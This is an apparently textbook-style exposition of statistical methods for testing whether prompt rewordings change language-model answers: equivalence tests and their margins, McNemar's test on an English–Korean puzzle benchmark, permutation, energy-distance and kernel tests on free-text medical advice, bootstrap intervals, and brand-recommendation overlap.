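Translation is a drastic rewording meant to keep the meaning. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight puzzle types, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, the same program generated the puzzles for both languages with the same difficulty settings, and fixed templates turned them into English or Korean, giving 2,400 puzzles per language. The comparison covers the 12 of 15 tested models that scored above 3% on the whole benchmark.

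The team fixed a margin of ±10 percentage points in advance. They took it from the tolerance they had allowed when tuning the puzzles, which was 10 points either side of a target. The targets were for a reference model to solve about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The gaps between Korean and English ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. All 12 models passed the equivalence test, and the largest p-value was about 0.0003 after a correction for testing 12 models.

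For three of the types, the English and Korean versions came from the same random seeds, which gave each model 900 matched pairs. Matched pairs allow a more sensitive comparison, *McNemar's test*. It uses only the puzzles that the model solved in one language but not the other, because the rest don't show which language is easier. Let b be the number solved only in English and c the number solved only in Korean. If language makes no difference on average, each of these b + c puzzles is equally likely to be in either group. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and the difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84, the same threshold as for a 2 × 2 table.

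McNemar's test found a significant difference for four of the 12 models. Three of them did better in English and one, EXAONE-4.0, did better in Korean. The largest gap was 4.8 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a p-value of 0.01. On 900 pairs, that gap is a net difference of 43 puzzles. A p-value of 0.01 then implies that the model solved about 280 puzzles in only one language, roughly 160 in English and 120 in Korean.

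These four results are weaker than they look because they weren't corrected for the number of models. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.004 to be significant after correction. Still, chance would produce only 0.6 results below 5% on average, so language probably does matter a little for some of the models, though we can't tell which from these data. All 12 models again passed the paired version of the equivalence test on the same 900 pairs.

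McNemar's test measures a *net shift*. If the split had been 140 to 140, the test would have detected no shift, although 280 puzzles would have changed from solved to failed or back. The 280 changes also don't show that language mattered for 280 puzzles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran at temperature 1 and each puzzle counts once per language, so some of the changes are sampling noise. Estimating how many would require a rerun baseline, which means asking each puzzle several times in each language.

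Singh found the same cancellation in compressed models. Two versions of one model, compressed by different methods, scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions, even though 9.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right.

### How many draws it takes to show sameness

Suppose two wordings have exactly the same "yes" rate p. The observed difference then varies around zero, and TOST succeeds when it lands within Δ − 1.645 SE of zero, on either side. For 80% power, chance may push it out 20% of the time, or 10% on each side. Since 10% of a normal distribution lies above 1.28 standard deviations, the margin must be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors wide. Solving for the number of draws per wording gives

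n = 8.56 × 2p(1 − p) / Δ².

| "Yes" rate under both wordings | Margin ±10 points | Margin ±5 points | Margin ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 430 | 1,710 | 10,700 |
| 80% | 275 | 1,100 | 6,850 |
| 90% | 155 | 620 | 3,850 |

A worked example from UC Davis Health compares a new drug with a standard one. With an 85% response rate and a 10-point margin, it requires 219 patients per group, which agrees with the formula.

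Showing that a 10-point difference is absent thus takes slightly more draws than detecting one (430 against 385 from a starting rate of 50%). Around a rate of 50%, an experiment with fewer than about 135 draws per wording can't rule out a 10-point difference even if the two samples match perfectly, because its 90% interval is wider than ±10 points.

For 80% power assuming no true difference, the sample-size formula for an equivalence test uses 1.28, where the formula for detecting a difference uses 0.84. Singh's planning tables aim for 80% power under that assumption but use 0.84, which gives only 60%, because chance puts the observed difference outside the range that passes the test 20% of the time on each side. The tables are still useful for showing how many fewer questions a paired design needs. When two systems answer the same questions, the variance depends on how often their results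 disagree, and compressed models typically disagreed with the originals on 14% of questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. For a ±2-point margin, Singh gives 2,164 questions with pairing and 7,727 without. Using 1.28 raises the paired figure to about 3,000.

All of these sample sizes assume that the true difference is zero, but two wordings rarely have exactly the same rate. If the rates are 50% and 52%, showing that they differ by less than 5 points takes about 3,400 draws per wording instead of 1,710, because only 3 points of room remain. For the Fisher pair, a 10-point margin leaves 2.2 points of room. With 1,000 draws per wording, the test passes only about half the time, and 80% power takes about 2,100.

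### Scores under paraphrase

Equivalence tests also work on scores. *GENIE* (2026) introduces a score for how novel a story is on each of six features, such as plot, setting and perspective, compared with a large collection of other stories. Paraphrasing a story should not change these scores. To check this, *GENIE* used three paraphrases of each of 100 stories and ran two one-sided tests on the 300 pairs of original and paraphrase. These were *bootstrap* tests, which estimate how much the average difference varies by redrawing the observed pairs at random, here 10,000 times. The margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the original scores.

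All six features passed the equivalence test. The average change under paraphrase was 0.01, compared with 0.04 to 0.35 when the researchers deliberately edited the feature. The edits are needed to show that the measure responds to changes that matter, because a measure that gave every story the same score would pass any equivalence test.

Three of five existing measures failed the paraphrase test. One that passed, based on how well the texts compress, shows how much a margin in standard deviations depends on which standard deviation is used. The paper gives its effect size under paraphrase as 1.25, which is very large by convention. That figure divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, which was tiny because nearly every paraphrase moved the score by a similar small amount. The equivalence margin is a fraction of the standard deviation of the original scores, so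 a consistent shift can still pass if it is small compared with the differences between stories, as it was here. The test is also somewhat overconfident if it resampled the 300 pairs as if they were independent, since each story contributes three pairs.

### Who sets the margin

The result of an equivalence test is only as meaningful as its margin. Medicine has the most developed practice for setting margins, and regulators of clinical trials require them to be set in advance, on both statistical and clinical grounds. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100-millimetre line. The smallest difference that counts is 9 millimetres, because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point.

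Experiments on language models seldom have anything comparable. The published justifications vary a good deal in quality:

- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points to test whether the eight models in its "ceiling" group were equivalent on a measure called fidelity deviation. That group differs from the paper's high-fidelity group by 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference within it would hardly affect which model to choose. The paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7.
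- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations, and argued that this is less than the typical variation between human annotators.
- *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared exam questions written by models with real ones from the SAT, an American college admission test. It chose 0.2 standard deviations partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples.
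- *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used 10 percentage points and states that its archived materials contain no outside rationale for the number.

The third justification is somewhat suspect, because a researcher's resources don't determine how large a difference users can tolerate. If a study is too small to test its proper margin, its result is inconclusive, and widening the margin hides that. The fourth study did at least report that it failed to show equivalence. Its estimated differences over 40 tasks were −10.00 and −9.58 points, with equivalence p-values of 0.500 and 0.471. An estimate exactly on the margin always gives a p-value of 0.5, because the data then fit a true difference just outside the margin as well as one just inside it.

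For yes/no answers, the customary margin of 0.2 standard deviations depends on the "yes" rate. At a rate of 50%, the standard deviation of one answer is 50 points, so the margin is 10 points. At 95%, the margin is about 4.4 points. A shift from 50% to 59% would therefore count as negligible and one from 95% to 90% would not, regardless of how the answers are used.

NOLLI's margin of ±10 points suits the benchmark's own purpose, since the team doesn't claim to control difficulty more finely than that, but it is generous for other purposes. The model Solar-100B solved 14.7% of the puzzles in English and 17.4% in Korean, so a 10-point drop would have removed most of its score without counting as a difference. The Fisher pair would also pass at ±10, although a gap of that size would matter to a firm that used the answers to approve applications. NOLLI warns that equivalence within the margin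 does not mean equal accuracy.

### Reporting the tightest margin

A researcher with no good reason to choose a particular margin can instead report the smallest margin at which the test would have shown equivalence. This margin is the absolute value of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors, which equals the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used equivalence testing to study whether models can report changes that researchers make to their internal computations. Over 11,216 paired trials, the probability that a model's report scored a real change above a sham one was about 50.07%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ferrara notes that with so many trials even a trivial effect would rule out chance, so testing for a difference from exactly 50% is the wrong test. The tightest equivalence margin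 was 0.15 percentage points, which is useful even to readers who had no margin in mind.

The same calculation on NOLLI's published rates, considering each model separately, gives 7.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 7.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, and between 2.8 and 4.4 for the other ten models. Reporting only that all 12 are equivalent within ±10 points hides this difference. A reader who can accept a loss of 5 points needs the tighter figures to see that ten of the models qualify and two might not.

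*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not use them to declare equivalence, because they were computed from the data. In one of its replications, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but with 33 observations the bound was 0.43. The paper therefore treats the result as inconclusive, whereas an ordinary test would have reported no significant difference.

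Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, go further and argue that the bound should replace the fixed-margin test in most cases. In at least 95% of experiments, the true effect is smaller than the margin reported by this method. If someone's loss from a decision grows with the effect, the loss calculated at the reported margin is therefore an upper limit on their real loss with the same 95% probability, whichever decision they make. A pass or fail at a fixed margin is as informative only if the loss jumps at exactly that margin. They reason that such jumps are uncommon in real decisions, because otherwise people would find margins easier to choose.

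Reporting the smallest margin at which an equivalence test passes has drawn two objections. Ng (2003) pointed out that if the researcher reran the identical experiment with that margin fixed in advance, the test would pass only about half the time. Campbell and Gustafson (2021) objected that the original test passes at that margin by construction. Both are right, so "we showed equivalence within 7.4 points" is misleading, because it implies that the margin was chosen in advance. The bound supports only "the difference is probably below 7.4 points".

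A bound's confidence guarantee breaks if a researcher chooses the confidence level after seeing the results, for example by quoting the smaller bound at 90% or 80% because the one at 95% was disappointing. Koobs and Koning address this problem with *e-values*. An e-value is a number, computed from the data, whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. They compute one for every possible margin, which gives a curve of margins against confidence levels, and readers may pick any point on it afterwards. The guarantee then holds on average over the levels people pick. However, a bound designed for the 95% level alone is tighter at that level. Curves from independent studies can also be combined by multiplying the e-values for each margin.

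### A range set by equivalent wordings

An equivalence margin depends on how the answers will be used. Acharyya and colleagues instead set the scale by the model's behaviour under harmless rewordings. The user lists wordings that ought to count as the same question, and the null hypothesis is that the new wording's "yes" rate lies within the range that these wordings span. This null hypothesis is *composite* because it covers many possible rates. Researchers in drug safety have used a similar idea to calibrate p-values in observational studies.

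For the Fisher question, Acharyya and colleagues built the family of wordings by combining an optional "Prof." or "Professor", one of several spellings of the name, "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". They put "Was he a great man?" at the end of every wording.

1. Sample m wordings at random from the family and take r draws of each, which gives m estimated "yes" rates.
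2. Take r draws of the new wording and estimate its rate.
3. Find the smallest distance between the new rate and any of the m others.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if this distance exceeds a threshold ε.

The three numbers involve tradeoffs. If m is small, the sampled wordings leave gaps in the range, and a harmless new wording may fall into one. Increasing m makes it more likely that some sampled wording lands near the new rate by chance, which hides a real difference. It also means fewer draws of each wording and noisier rates, because the budget limits m × r. A lower threshold catches smaller differences but requires sampled wordings that cover the range more densely.

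To connect m with ε, suppose that the family's true rates are spread evenly between a and b. Each sampled wording then has a probability of at least ε/(b − a) of lying within ε of a harmless new wording, even one at the edge of the range. The probability that all m miss it, which is the false-positive rate if the researcher knows the rates exactly, is at most (1 − ε/(b − a))^m. With a range from 40% to 60%, keeping the false-positive rate at or below 10% requires 22 wordings for a threshold of 2 points and 45 for a threshold of 1 point. If the rates are estimated, the bound needs an extra term for sampling noise, which shrinks as r grows.

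In practice, a and b are unknown, so the procedure begins with a pilot of 20 wordings and 50 draws of each. It then uses the lowest and highest estimates to search for the combination of m, r and ε that should give the most power while keeping the bound within the limit. In one run with a budget of 5 million draws, the pilot estimates ranged from 89.8% to 100%, and the search yielded 26 wordings, 192,307 draws of each, and a threshold of 8.5 points.

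The team tried three new wordings, repeating the test 250 times at most budgets:

- *"R.A. Fisher was a statistician."* With this wording taken out of the family beforehand, the test seldom rejected it, unlike a test of exact equality.
- *"R.A. Fisher was a geneticist."* The test detected this change when the budget was large enough.
- *"R.A. Fisher was a eugenicist."* The test detected this change with high power.

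The order makes sense, since "eugenicist" changes what the question is about far more than full stops do.

The main drawback is the number of draws the test needs. With a 10% limit on false positives, already looser than the usual 5%, the smallest budget at which the error bound held was 2 million draws. Below that, the test still ran and often rejected the right wordings, but it had no guarantee, and the team suspects that its power there is inflated. The bound contains a term of 2m/√r, so quadrupling the draws per wording only halves that term. In the 5-million run this term alone is 0.119, so the theorem as stated doesn't quite guarantee 10% even there. Judging by the team's figures for the whole experiment, 2 million one-word answers from a small model cost about $20 and take about ten hours on one graphics processor. For a model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer,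 2 million draws require a billion tokens.

The pilot can also overestimate the range across wordings. If 20 wordings all had a true rate of exactly 95%, 50 draws of each would typically produce estimates from 88% to 100%, which is about as wide as the range in the example. Sampling noise alone could therefore account for most of the estimated range. An overestimated range makes the procedure less likely to flag a new wording. With the 8.5-point threshold, a new wording 8 points below every sampled wording would still pass.

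The assumption of evenly spread rates is more worrying because it can fail in the other direction. The team's histogram of the family's rates is uneven, and they name mixtures of other distributions as future work. Suppose most harmless wordings have similar rates, and only 2% have rates within the threshold of some outlying harmless wording's rate. A sample of 20 wordings then misses that 2% in 67% of cases, and the test wrongly rejects the outlying wording just as often. Such outliers are rare in this example, so the error rate averaged over harmless wordings may stay low, but the guarantee is supposed to cover every rate in the range.

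A check that needs fewer draws avoids the assumption by slightly changing the null hypothesis, to the claim that the new wording is one more random member of the family. It compares the new wording with 39 harmless ones, using the same number of draws for each. If the claim is true, every wording is equally likely to have the highest estimated rate, and likewise the lowest, so the new one has the highest or lowest of the 40 rates in at most 5% of experiments, ties aside. With 200 draws per wording, this takes 8,000 draws. The check can miss real differences, because noise in the estimated rates widens the family's apparent range and the new wording's rate has to be above or below all 39 others.

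The result depends on which wordings the family includes. A user who thinks that "biostatistician" changes the question will write a narrower family and reject the null hypothesis more often. If a model's "yes" rate varies between 40% and 95% across harmless rewordings, almost no edit will fall outside that range. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know whether an edit does more than ordinary rewording. But for a firm that needs stable decisions, the variation is a problem, and the firm can detect it only by testing against a margin it chooses.

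## Free-text answers to medical questions: permutation and bootstrap tests

The tests described so far count how often each answer occurs. When a model answers a health question with a paragraph of advice, two draws rarely match word for word, so nearly every answer would have a count of one. Rauba and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how similar the answers are to one another.

They asked nine models a health question, then asked it again with a role instruction in front, such as "Act as a doctor". Four of the eight roles were medical, and the team expected these not to change the answers. The other four, which the team expected to change the answers, were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

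### From paragraphs to a p-value

The method has seven steps:

1. Draw k answers to the original question and k answers to the question with the role instruction.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model. The team mostly used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.
3. Compute the *cosine similarity* of every pair of original answers. This score depends on the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Twenty answers give 190 pairs, and their scores serve as the rerun baseline.
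4. Compute the similarity of every pair made of one original and one new answer. Twenty answers per wording give 400 such pairs.
5. Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are. The team uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, and reports it as the effect size.
6. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two sets of k, and repeat steps 3 to 5. Do this B times.
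7. Count the splits whose distance is at least as large as the real one. With the plus-one correction described for simulated p-values, the p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

Steps 6 and 7 repeat the label shuffle from the sparse tables, which is called a *permutation test*. The random splits need no new answers from the model, which are usually the main cost. They also help in interpreting the effect size, because the distance stays near 0.2 even where the test detects no change, for a reason the brand recommendations make clear.

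### Shuffling answers, not scores

The test relies on *exchangeability*. If the role instruction has no effect, every ordering of the 2k answers is equally probable, so it doesn't matter which of them carry the label "original". Answers drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability can fail if a researcher collects all the answers to one wording on Monday and all those to the other on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight. Alternating the two wordings prevents this.

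Similarity scores are not exchangeable, because each answer contributes to many of them. Suppose the role has no effect, and one of the 20 original answers is a refusal that resembles none of the other 39. It produces 19 low scores among the 190 pairs within the original set (10%) and 20 among the 400 pairs across the two sets (5%). Shuffling the 590 scores gives a gap of 5 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the role seems to have a significant effect. Shuffling the answers instead puts the refusal in one set or the other, and the gap is 5 points either way, so the p-value is 1. This is sensible, since all 39 low scores come from one unusual answer.

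The published version shuffles answers, but an earlier version, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), may have shuffled scores. Its test assumes exchangeability "in the similarity space", and its formula permutes the two sets of scores, although an appendix describes pooling the answers. That version also tested paraphrases of a question, and the share with a p-value below 5% ranged from 5% for GPT-3.5 to 45% for MagicPrompt, with GPT-4 at 15%. A valid test would flag about 5% of paraphrases that had no effect. If the procedure shuffled scores, false positives could account for some of the excess over 5%.

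### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model gives four serious answers to the original question, but three jokes and one serious answer when asked to respond as a comedian. Let two answers of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and two of different kinds 0.7. To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the average similarity within the original set minus the average similarity across the two sets.

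The original answers are all alike, so the first average is 0.90. Of the 16 pairs across the sets, 4 match, so the second average is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15.

There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two sets of four. The gap depends only on how many of the three jokes are in the first set.

| Jokes in the first set | Number of splits | Average within the first set | Average across the sets | Gap |
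|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.77 | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Five of the 70 splits, including the real one, have a gap of 0.15, and none has a larger gap. The p-value is 5/70, or 7.1%, so the effect is not significant, even though three of the four comedian answers were jokes.

With four draws per wording, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%, which occurs only when the real split has the largest gap of all 70 splits. Some statistics give the same value when the two sets are swapped, so their smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. As with Fisher's exact test, three draws per wording are too few to reject at the 5% level.

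The hand calculation needs no plus-one correction, because the 70 splits include the real one. With ten draws per wording there are 184,756 splits, so it is easier to sample them at random and apply the correction. Rauba and colleagues report some p-values below 0.001, which requires at least 1,000 shuffles, but they don't state how many shuffles or draws they used.

### Eight roles and nine models

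The table gives the distance for each model and role. A dagger marks a p-value below 5%.

| Model | Doctor | Nurse | Medical practitioner | Medical supervisor | Comedian | Robot | NeurIPS reviewer | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32† | 0.15 | 0.28† | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26† | 0.28† | 0.33† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36† | 0.31† | 0.30† | 0.19 |
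| GPT-2 | 0.20 | 0.30† | 0.33† | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.27† |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.41† | 0.24† | 0.30† | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.29† | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28† |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31† | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37† |

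For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant, but five of the eight tests with other roles were. Rauba and colleagues conclude that these larger models are stable where they should be. They consider smaller models less robust because those models don't show this pattern.

The conclusion about smaller models is only partly right. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team counts as small, has the same pattern as the two GPT models, with significant results for three of the other roles but none of the medical ones. In the remaining six models, 7 of 24 tests of medical roles were significant, compared with 3 of 24 tests of other roles, the reverse of what the team expected. Two of the six were odd choices because GPT-2 was trained only to continue text and MagicPrompt writes prompts for an image generator, so neither can be expected to follow a role instruction.

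Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt had no significant result for any role. This could mean that their answers are stable, or that they vary so much from draw to draw that the test can't detect the effect of a role. With 72 tests, chance alone would produce three or four p-values below 5%, a problem addressed in the medical vignettes on patient gender.

The p-value depends on both the distance and the cell's own reference distribution, and the shuffled distances are larger in some cells than in others. For example, a distance of 0.24 is significant for Gemma as a nurse, but 0.28 isn't for Mistral as a reviewer.

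### How much depends on the embedding and the distance

The test found no significant change for medical roles, but this result depends heavily on the embedding model used to measure similarity. An appendix repeats the role experiment with three other embedding models, and all four medical roles become significant with each, mostly with p-values below 0.001. With each of the three, the child's answers are at least five times as far from the original as those of any medical role, while the robot's are no further than those of the medical roles. "Act as a doctor" therefore seems to change the answers a little and "Act as a child" a lot, and the embedding model determines whether the test detects the small change.

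Another appendix compares distance measures. The effect is significant for two of the eight roles with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and for all eight with the *energy distance*, explained below. These results contradict the team's summary, which describes the significance decisions as consistent across measures. The ranking of the roles by effect size is much more consistent.

Question length also matters. When the team varied it from 100 to 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect at 800 or 900. Between 100 and 800 tokens, the results were erratic. At 600, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect and the comedian role did not.

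In a second experiment, on advice about heart disease, Rauba and colleagues made two kinds of changes to a patient's record: harmless ones that should not affect the advice, such as a different name, and important ones that should, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group. For each model, they set the threshold so that the test flagged a given share of the harmless changes, then counted how many of the important changes it flagged. According to their conference poster, when the test flagged 5% of the harmless changes, it detected between 2% (Gemma) and 23% (Mistral) of the important ones. For GPT-3.5 it detected 4%, no better than flagging changes at random.

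The team uses these rates to compare models, reasoning that a good model changes its advice when the facts change. But a rate can also be low because the test misses real changes. A model might correctly add a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a long list of otherwise identical advice, and the embedding of the whole answer might hardly move. Someone would have to read the answers, or extract the recommended drug from each, to find out whether the low rate comes from the model or the test.

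### What the test can miss

A permutation test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the threshold whatever statistic the researcher picks, so a poor choice only reduces power. Rauba and colleagues warn that a non-significant result means only that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure. "Take 5 mg daily" and "Take 50 mg daily" may have very similar embeddings, although the difference could harm a patient.

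The method can also miss a change because it compares original answers with one another and with the new answers, but never compares the new answers with one another. Suppose the model recommends a statin in half of its original answers and only exercise in the other half, and a role instruction makes it recommend a statin every time. Two original answers agree half the time, and so do an original answer and a new one. The two sets of scores therefore have the same distribution, so the true distance is zero and taking more draws doesn't help.

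The result also depends on which wording the researcher treats as the original. If the original is the wording that always gets a statin as the answer, its answers always agree with one another but agree with the other wording's answers only half the time, so the test easily detects the difference.

### Energy distance and kernel tests

The energy distance fixes this by including the spread of the new answers. It is twice the average distance between an original and a new answer, minus the average distance between two original answers, minus the average distance between two new ones. In the statin example, with a distance of 0 between answers that agree and 1 between answers that don't, this gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. For yes/no answers in general, it equals twice the square of the difference between the two "yes" rates, so it is zero only when the rates are equal.

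Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, use the energy distance to find which words in a prompt matter. They replace each word with synonyms and compare the answers. Their published code uses 40 answers per prompt and 500 shuffles, and omits the plus-one correction.

They compute the energy distance from the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, this energy distance equals the squared distance between the average embedding of the original answers and that of the new ones, so the test will probably miss a change that leaves the two averages close. This could happen if half the answers to one wording urge surgery and half urge waiting, while all the answers to another recommend a middle course. The energy distance based on ordinary straight-line distance doesn't have this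 weakness, because it is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

A more sensitive test of exact equality is also more likely to reject harmless rewordings. Acharyya and colleagues asked a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to "Describe why you think RA Fisher was a great statistician", with and without full stops in the initials. They ran the energy test 1,000 times, each time drawing 100 answers per wording from a pool of 1,000 per wording. The test rejected equality far more often than they wanted. They leave for future work a free-text version of their own test against a family of harmless wordings.

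The rank check described for yes/no rates can be adapted to free-text answers. The researcher takes the new wording and 39 harmless ones, and for each of the 40 computes the energy distance between its answers and the pooled answers to the other 39. If the new wording is just another harmless one, there is only a 1 in 40 chance that it has the largest distance.

*Kernel tests* generalize the energy distance by using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average score within the first set plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two sets. If the kernel is 1 minus the distance, this statistic equals the energy distance.

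In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used kernel tests to check whether companies that host Meta's open Llama models serve the same model that Meta released. They compared the hosts' answers with answers from Meta's weights, scoring only pairs of answers to the same prompt. The tests flagged 11 of 31 hosted versions as different, for less than $1 per version.

The paper shows how much the kernel matters:

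- A kernel that records only whether each answer is correct can detect a change in accuracy and nothing else.
- A kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in principle detect any difference. With few draws, though, no two long texts may be identical, and the test then has nothing to work with.
- A kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token did best. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, over 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text.

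The third kernel is a poor choice for testing whether a rewording changes the meaning of the answers. An extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later token, so two answers with the same advice can have a score near zero. The high power in these experiments came partly from sensitivity to surface differences, which is useful for auditing a host but usually unwanted when comparing two wordings.

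One test can cover many questions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which monitors hosted models for changes over time, computes an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the distances. It shuffles answers only within a prompt. Shuffling across prompts would mix answers about heart disease with answers about headaches, and the differences between topics would hide any effect of the change.

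### Bootstrap intervals for the size of an effect

The *bootstrap* gives a confidence interval for an effect size, which shows how precisely the experiment measured it. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the answers to the first wording, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher does the same for the second wording, then computes the effect size from the two new samples. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the effect sizes form an approximate 95% confidence interval. For the Fisher pair, with 87 and 95 "yes" answers in 100 draws each, the difference is 8 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 16.

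The permutation test pools the answers and shuffles their wording labels, to imitate an experiment in which wording has no effect. The bootstrap resamples each set of answers separately, to imitate repeating the actual experiment. The permuted differences therefore centre on zero and give a p-value, while the bootstrapped differences centre on the observed difference and give an interval. The bootstrap lacks the permutation test's guarantee for small samples, because it uses the sample in place of the full answer distribution, which a small sample can represent poorly.

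The bootstrap interval fails most visibly when a rate is near 0 or 1. If a model answers "yes" in all 20 draws, every bootstrap sample also contains 20 "yes" answers, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The data don't justify that certainty, because a model with a true rate of 86% would produce 20 "yes" answers about 5% of the time. More draws help only slowly. At a true rate of 99%, 37% of 100-draw samples contain only "yes" answers, and each of those samples gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. The *Wilson interval*, a standard formula for rates, is a better choice here because it gives 84% to 100% for 20 "yes" answers in 20 draws.

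With few draws, bootstrap intervals are too narrow even for rates or scores in the middle of the range. For the average of four scores from a bell-shaped distribution, a 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average only about 80% of the time.

Bootstrapping exaggerates the distance between free-text answers to two wordings because it repeats answers within each set. In a bootstrap sample of 20 answers, about one pair in 20 within a set consists of the same answer twice, with a similarity of exactly 1, which makes the answers in that set look more alike than they are. Pairs across the two sets match exactly only if the model wrote the same text for both wordings. The distance also can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, and an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of an effect. For free text, it is safer to take the p-value from a permutation test and bootstrap a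 simpler quantity, such as the share of answers that recommend a statin.

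## Brand recommendations: why measured distances are too large in small samples

Someone who asks an AI assistant for "the best CRM" (software for keeping track of customers) usually gets a short list of brands. Companies pay monitoring services to count how often their brand appears in such lists, and those services typically send the same few prompts at regular intervals. If a slightly different phrasing would produce a different list, the counts are weak evidence about the brand. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* uses its 6,000-run rerun baseline, described earlier, to judge how much rewording matters.

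The team, from the company Unusual, expanded about 20 prompts into about five variants each. They ran every variant 20 times in each of three setups, all with web search: OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, the same model at high effort, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. This added about 6,000 runs. Two other models then read each answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both agreed it was.

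The team compared two lists using their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of three brands that share two score 2/4, or 50%.

| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model and effort, run again | 50–61% |
| Same prompt, OpenAI's model and Anthropic's | 33% |
| Cosmetic rewording, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" | 28.8% (interval 21.5–36.1%) |
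| Added constraint, such as "CRM" and "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people" | 13.5% (interval 9.8–17.5%) |

The 29% overlap is evidence that rewording matters only because reruns of one prompt overlap by 50% or more. If seven brands suited the buyer equally well and the model picked three of them at random in every run, two lists would overlap by 30% on average, even with an identical prompt.

The 14% figure is even weaker evidence about the effect of paraphrasing. A startup with fewer than 50 staff needs different software from a bank, so a good model should change its list when the buyer adds that detail. Only the cosmetic rewordings test whether phrasing matters when the request stays the same.

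The paper also converts overlaps into the share of each list that changes. For two lists of equal length with overlap J, this share is 1 − 2J/(1 + J), which gives 55% for cosmetic rewordings. The paper reports 33–38% for reruns, but its formula gives 24–33%, so the difference between cosmetic rewordings and reruns is slightly larger than reported.

### A baseline from the same prompts

The main weakness is that the rerun baseline comes from 50 separate prompts, not from the 20 or so that the team reworded. This matters because some prompts give more stable answers than others. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from Germany and the United States, 50 times each, and collected 60,000 answers. Lists from reruns overlapped by 60% on average, close to the brand study's baseline. But on a stability score that gives more weight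 to the top of the list, about two thirds of the variation came from the individual prompt, and less than 5% from the topic, engine and country together. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves were more stable than prompts from existing collections.

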